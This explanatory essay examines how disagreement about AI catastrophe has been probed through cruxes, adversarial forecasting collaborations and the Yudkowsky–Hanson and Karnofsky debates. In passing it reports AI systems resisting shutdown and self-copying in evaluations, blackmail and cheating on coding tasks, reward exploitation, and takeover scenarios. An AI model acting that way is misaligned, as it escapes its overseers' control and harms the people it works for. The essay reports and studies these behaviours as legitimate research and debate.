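*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the most careful search for cruxes in the debate about AI catastrophe. The researchers worked with the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023 to run an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their views.

Eleven "skeptics" and eleven "concerned" participants debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

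| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |

The groups exchanged arguments online and in about 35 moderated one-hour video calls. By the end, each could summarize the other's case well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

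Participants and researchers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions that events would settle by 2030. They made forecasts on the best 33. Each person estimated how likely a "yes" was, and how likely catastrophe would be given a "yes". The researchers calculated the forecast for a "no" from these answers.

They then scored each question in two ways. "Value of information" is how much the answer should change one person's forecast, compared with being told for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. In one of the study's examples, a person who gives the catastrophe a 25% chance sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower their forecast to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, their forecast rises to 29.7%. A question like that is only 5 to 10% as valuable as knowing for certain. "Value of discrimination" is how much the answer should narrow or widen the gap between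 two people's forecasts.

One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between opponents was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

Arithmetic explains part of this disappointing result. Suppose both people think an event is 20% likely. The concerned person's estimate would rise from 25% to 45% if the event happened and fall to 20% if it did not, while the skeptic's would rise from 1% to 3% or fall to 0.5%. The gap between them, now 24 points, would become 42 or 19.5, which averages out at 24 (0.2 × 42 + 0.8 × 19.5). Two people who agree on how likely an event is cannot expect its outcome to bring them closer on average. They have to disagree about its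 likelihood too, which is why a double crux must itself be in dispute.

Rosenberg and colleagues give other explanations. Events before 2030 may provide little evidence about what will happen by 2100. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. The two sides might also interpret the same question differently. If they were told that an AI had resisted being shut down, a concerned participant might imagine it defying a government, while a skeptic might imagine a technicality.

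The groups' best questions were also mostly different, as we would expect from Lewis's argument. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The skeptics would learn most from new lethal technologies, or from seeing AI systems seek power in harmful ways. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and expected the world to change slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from the many species that died out after humans arrived. These starting points resemble the professional outlooks and hard-to-explain intuitions on Yudkowsky's list, and a question about 2030 may have little bearing on them.

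The study does not show that double crux fails in general. The researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, and the skeptics had already kept their forecasts below 1% through an earlier tournament in which participants tried to persuade one another. The scores also measure how much people expected to change their minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that if one question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

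### What researchers have found since

The study was published in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Better questions may help somewhat. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional trees*, researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find events that would change their forecasts. Their work provided initial evidence that structured interviews produce more informative questions than the usual methods.

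Adversarial collaborations on other subjects also rarely end in conversion. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34% reported some change of belief and 24% reported none. About 41% gave answers too complicated to classify, often saying that each theory held under different conditions. That result is useful, but easy to miss when looking only for changed minds.

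*Why They Disagree* (2025) compared the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists about AI made on the Lex Fridman podcast. It concluded that the two sides differ mainly over causes and predictions, and less over morals, which fits the institute's findings. But an analysis of what people say in public can map only their stated objections. The same limit applies to asking a language model to find the cruxes, as in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026). One of its prompts has the model break a forecasting question into four to eight smaller ones and pick those on which reasonable forecasters would disagree. This could shorten two opponents' search for cruxes, though they would still have to check whether the answers would change their minds.

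You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a September 2025 follow-up to the earlier tournament, in which both experts and superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that then occurred. These results may not have brought the two sides closer on catastrophe, because progress in many AI abilities was not a strong crux for either group in the 2023 study. Most of that study's questions will be settled by 2030, when researchers can compare how much participants said they would change their views with how much they do.

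## How AI-risk advocates and critics have used it on each other

Two days after his post, Yudkowsky put its question to Hanson in a follow-up, *True Sources of Disagreement*. On a walk the day before, he had worn himself out asking what he really knew about how much of AI depends on a few large insights and how much on unavoidable detail. He found it hard to see how Hanson could have done any of that work for him.

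### Hanson and "unvetted abstractions"

Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's "unvetted abstractions", meaning theoretical concepts that specialists had not tested against experience. Yudkowsky doubted that this was Hanson's true rejection and looked for evidence in how Hanson treated his own work.

He compared two models of growth, Yudkowsky's and Hanson's. In Yudkowsky's, simulated human minds do research on the computers they run on, so faster computers also mean faster research. If y is the logarithm of computing speed, then with ordinary human researchers dy/dt = 1 and speed grows exponentially. With simulated ones, dy/dt = e^y, and the solution, y = −ln(C − t), goes to infinity as the time t approaches a fixed date C. Yudkowsky did not insist that real growth would go that far. Hanson's paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* adapted a simple economic model to a world in which computers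 can do people's jobs. Hanson had called it an "early but crude attempt".

Yudkowsky's model and Hanson's both described a world nobody had seen, and Yudkowsky expected most economists to reject the results of either. He thought his own used less new mathematics, if anything. A rule against unvetted abstractions, if applied evenly, would count against both models. He asked "in all humility" whether Hanson really followed such a rule or disliked Yudkowsky's premises and conclusions for other reasons, which might be good ones. He wanted to hear those reasons because the stated one left him little to discuss. His argument was about redesigning minds and speeding them up, and nobody had relevant experience to test it against.

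Hanson replied that he had also given more detailed reasons, one of which applies to the equation above. A model of two things that speed each other up, with everything else left out, including diminishing returns, can suggest growth to infinity. In practice, dozens of factors usually change together, with several such loops among them, and overall growth is still ordinary exponential growth. He also said that most of the blog's readers could not judge which model was better vetted, while thousands of specialists had spent decades on models of this kind.

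Yudkowsky objected only to the appeal to vetting, not to the detailed reasons, and the two discussed finding a referee. Yudkowsky suggested James Miller. Hanson, unsure that Miller had done much research on growth, proposed a colleague, Garett Jones. Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson and Jones had already talked about the question, because he himself would not propose a referee whose opinions he had influenced. Jones had read and liked Hanson's paper, but he and Hanson had not discussed Yudkowsky's ideas. The chapter ends with their agreement that Hanson would pass on Jones's answer by email.

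Comparing a person's rule with their own practice is a good way to look for their true rejection, because it doesn't require guessing their motives. Here the comparison showed at most that vetting was not Hanson's only reason, and he had never said it was. The referee might not have settled much either. Yudkowsky had already said that he wouldn't necessarily trust growth economists, because all their experience was with humans.

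Hanson also brought up motives in his summary of the debate, just before Yudkowsky's follow-up. He calculated that 20 insights, each doubling an AI's power, would multiply it by about a million. He thought this was far too little to take over the world, so Yudkowsky's scenario needed many more insights or much stronger ones. Hanson remarked that such a scenario was "quite flattering to Einstein wannabes", since it would make people with deep insights more valuable than ever. He also based his doubts on the AI research he had looked at, where he saw a few designs being reused and systems that had too little knowledge.

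Yudkowsky thought emotion probably contributed to Hanson's resistance, because Hanson described building a Friendly AI as "total war" and the result as "a God to rule us all". He admitted that others could suspect the same of him. Hanson seemed content with a future in which AIs with all sorts of motives did most of the work and humans relied on the old legal system for protection. Yudkowsky expected that future to end badly, but a critic could say he was emotionally unwilling to accept it.

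The next day they found that the same bias could support both their positions. Hanson cited research suggesting that people find a tragedy worse when a human caused it, and inferred that we worry too much about evil aliens and too little about accidents. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that people kept asking him about terrorists building an AI rather than about well-meant projects going wrong.

### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

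Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend Yudkowsky's institute. Holden Karnofsky had three main objections:

- Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design of a "Friendly" AI, he put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone simply switched it on.
- The institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one, while an agent would work out the best action and take it. Karnofsky thought that a very advanced AI could remain a tool, and would be much safer that way.
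- He was over 90% confident that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

He did much of what Yudkowsky asks in the post of someone who disagrees. He separated these objections from others, such as doubts about whether advanced AI was coming soon, and said he would have found the institute's case strong if he had held only the others. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply. He also said more impressive achievements or endorsements might change his mind. Clear statements from Thiel and Kurzweil in support of the institute's arguments would have moved him somewhat, but he suspected they were backing it for other reasons.

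Karnofsky also complained that when people did not accept the institute's arguments, its staff often seemed to conclude that those people were less rational, when they should have sharpened or reexamined the arguments. Yudkowsky's idea carries this danger because someone who expects stated objections to be excuses has less reason to learn from them.

In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, agreed with many of the complaints about how it had been run. The official replies, including a separate one by Yudkowsky about tools, totaled 13,940 words. Karnofsky accepted that some of his objections had less force if the institute's mission was to reduce AI risk in whatever way worked best, but said that a broader mission called for a more impressive organization. Wei Dai, a LessWrong member, asked Karnofsky to describe an organization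 that would be impressive enough.

A commenter then used Yudkowsky's phrase, suspecting that Karnofsky's "true rejection" was a fear of linking his own movement, already on the fringe, to beliefs that sounded nutty. Another commenter doubted this because Karnofsky had read most of the institute's material and disagreed with many specific claims. Karnofsky's own explanation was a deep difference in worldview over how to treat small chances of enormous benefits, a subject he had already raised in his original article.

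Karnofsky (2016) gave a fuller account in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. He had first guessed that the relevant experts had strong reasons not to worry about AI and were not bothering to explain them. He had thought the difference between tools and agents was a good candidate for such a reason. He changed his mind after getting to know AI researchers, seeing how people received *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI, and hearing reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico.

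If Karnofsky remembered correctly, his objection about tools partly stood in for his trust in experts. Even a perfect answer to it might have left him assuming that the experts had another reason for their view. This resembles what Yudkowsky described in 2008, except that Karnofsky's underlying reason was respectable and he had partly disclosed it. In 2012 he had already asked for better endorsements and said that he had long stayed out of the argument because others were better qualified.

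### The same move without the phrase

People still link to Yudkowsky's post, for example in a January 2026 comment and a reading group's announcement that May. Many of the links over the years come from discussions of subjects other than AI, such as cryonics. In recent arguments about AI catastrophe, people have often raised the same challenge in other words.

In 2023, fifteen years after the exchange over vetting, the two sides still disagreed about the burden of proof. When Hanson restated his view that year, a reader who expected catastrophe complained that he had left out the crux, whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson, who had argued from past rates of economic growth, answered that his critic offered no other way to estimate such rates and was combining several unlikely assumptions because they were logically possible.

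Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They argue that current training methods will give AI systems preferences very different from ours, and that once these systems are more powerful than we are, they will kill everyone while pursuing those preferences. *The title is reasonable*, a LessWrong post, defends the book against readers who thought its title broke the norms of good discussion. In the post's alternative title, the writer tells them, "I don't believe you that you actually disagree" with the core thesis. Yudkowsky had suggested humbly asking people whether their stated objection was their true rejection, but here the writer answers the question for them.

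Some of these critics may have been rejecting a different claim. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argued that nobody could be more than 90% sure of every hopeful assumption, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill answered that the book was not arguing for a 10% chance and that he had not been arguing against one. Someone can take the danger seriously and still reject the book's near certainty.

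Another defender of the book objected to critics who called its evidence unconvincing. He argued that weak evidence is no reason to disbelieve a claim, and that the critics should have said they thought the thesis unlikely to begin with. An opponent replied that if the leading experts write a whole book and it fails to convince, that is evidence against their thesis. Suppose a reader starts at 10%, and thinks such a book would have a 60% chance of convincing her if its thesis were true and a 20% chance if it were false. If it does not convince her, her odds fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 18, or about 5%. Her disbelief comes mostly from her low starting estimate, but the book's failure to convince her is also a reason for it.

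In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, accused Yudkowsky and Soares of fitting every result to their theory after the fact and described the method of their book as closer to theology than to science. That description resembles "end-of-the-world cult", one of the categories Yudkowsky had said people use to dismiss his ideas. But Barnett and colleagues warn against dismissing the pair as religious leaders, and they discuss the arguments at length.

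Some readers on the EA Forum focused more on the writers' feelings than on their arguments. One saw "bad blood" in the essay and compared its authors to meat eaters who attack vegans out of irritation. Another blamed Yudkowsky and Soares for provoking people with insults. Neither explanation helps anyone decide whether training gives AI systems alien preferences.

### Who has changed their mind, and how

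Yudkowsky's 2010 post *Logical Rudeness* describes people who switch to a new objection when someone answers their last one, without conceding anything. Observers can check whether someone has done this without knowing anyone's motives, which makes it a useful standard.

Karnofsky does well by this standard. In 2012 he said what might change his mind, and in 2016 he said what had changed it and which of his guesses had been wrong. He had asked for endorsements of the institute, but he changed his mind largely because of how other people saw the danger. His expectation that advanced AI would by default be a tool has also held up poorly, since companies now often let their models take actions.

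Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares neither foresaw today's language models nor predicted that models this capable would be easy to make friendly. They add that the two have answered each surprise by saying that their theory had allowed for it all along. In a point-by-point reply on LessWrong, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. responded to this only by saying that nobody knows of a goal that would be safe to give a powerful AI. That may be true, but S.K. neither defended the old predictions nor admitted that they failed, so the response is a fair example of logical rudeness on the advocates' side.

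One commenter hinted at the same charge against the critics, for insisting on empirical evidence. The charge doesn't fit very well, since the critics answer the theoretical arguments too. They point out, for example, that evolution can shape a brain only through genes, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly. A better complaint is that they never say what evidence would satisfy them. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behavior by AI systems, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and choosing to kill a person in an invented scenario. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is rare and typically human, but they don't say what an alien motive would look like. S.K. suggested as an example the fixation on spirals that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed.

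Alien preferences are not a crux for every advocate either, since some would still worry if AI systems were proven to think like people. S.K. argued that if AI systems turned out to have human drives, making them safe might be no easier than keeping the Germans from embracing Nazism. A commenter on the essay thought that any superintelligent being with preferences different from ours would be dangerous, even a human. Another commenter replied that alien preferences are certainly a crux for Yudkowsky and Soares, and that an argument that does not rely on such preferences is a different argument.

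Advocates can also claim too much credit for predictions that came true. The same discussion included a reply to people who praise Yudkowsky for foreseeing that AI systems would exploit flaws in their goals. Researchers had already seen this in 1998, when a simulated cyclist rode in circles because they rewarded it for riding toward a target but did not penalize it for riding away.

In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a similar doubt about a whole community. He thought that over about three years, people concerned about AI had become less convinced that progress would come in sudden jumps, and less gloomy in general. He did not think new evidence could fully explain the change. If people drop an argument without learning anything that counts against it, it may not have been what persuaded them.

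Two commenters on the Mechanize essay tried to arrange a bet, which would have made both commit in advance. The one who expected AI to transform or destroy the world saw no use for winnings afterward, so the doubter offered to pay $1,000 immediately. If the world was carrying on as usual at the end of 2034, the doubter would get back $2,000, adjusted for the growth of global stock markets. They had not agreed on terms when the discussion paused in 2026. Even if they had bet, the result would not reveal a true rejection, because the loser could say that only the timing was wrong.

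### When a motive matters

The writer C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for explaining why someone is wrong without first showing that they are. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, whose mother dismissed his father's point about the sides of a triangle by saying he made it because he was a man. Bulverism is a form of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from.

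In 2012, LessWrong members posted cynical explanations of both sides. One member suggested that rationalists worry about AI because it lets them be heroes without getting out of bed, whereas stopping an asteroid would require building and testing things. *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* was about critics of the institute's plan to build a Friendly AI. It noted that they could not agree on an alternative and listed seven, from computer security to not worrying at all. Either explanation could be true of some people, and we would still not know whether AI is dangerous. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in The Argument, says the only question that matters is whether the book's claim is correct.

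Motives matter more when listeners cannot check the argument and have to rely on someone's judgment. In a 2023 discussion, a critic noticed that people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often came to see AI as more dangerous, and suspected social pressure. A defender replied that the pressure to dismiss the danger is stronger everywhere else, because it sounds like science fiction. A career adviser who had found the arguments fairly persuasive responded to such worries by trusting the most alarmed experts somewhat less, and ended up estimating the risk at near 5%. This is a reasonable use of a suspicion about motives, because it reduces the weight given to testimony without discounting the arguments themselves.

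Suspicion about motives has to apply to both sides. Barnett and colleagues begin their essay by saying that critics think their work threatens the world, so they have an obvious interest in those critics being wrong. Yudkowsky has spent his career on the danger from AI and would find it hard to learn that he had been mistaken. A reader who can follow their arguments has little need to consider either side's motives.

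Suspicion can also be a reason to ask for better evidence. In the 2012 discussion of the institute, someone suggested that people who say "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" sometimes mean that a large new claim has made them suspect fraud. Such listeners need evidence that the speaker is honest, such as audited accounts, and more arguments about AI will not help much.

Asking works better than guessing when the other person is willing to answer. In a January 2014 transcript, *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk*, Muehlhauser says his last guess about Karnofsky's views was apparently wrong and that he wants to understand them. Karnofsky answers that he is interested in global catastrophes in general and doesn't think they should focus only on those that could end humanity's future.
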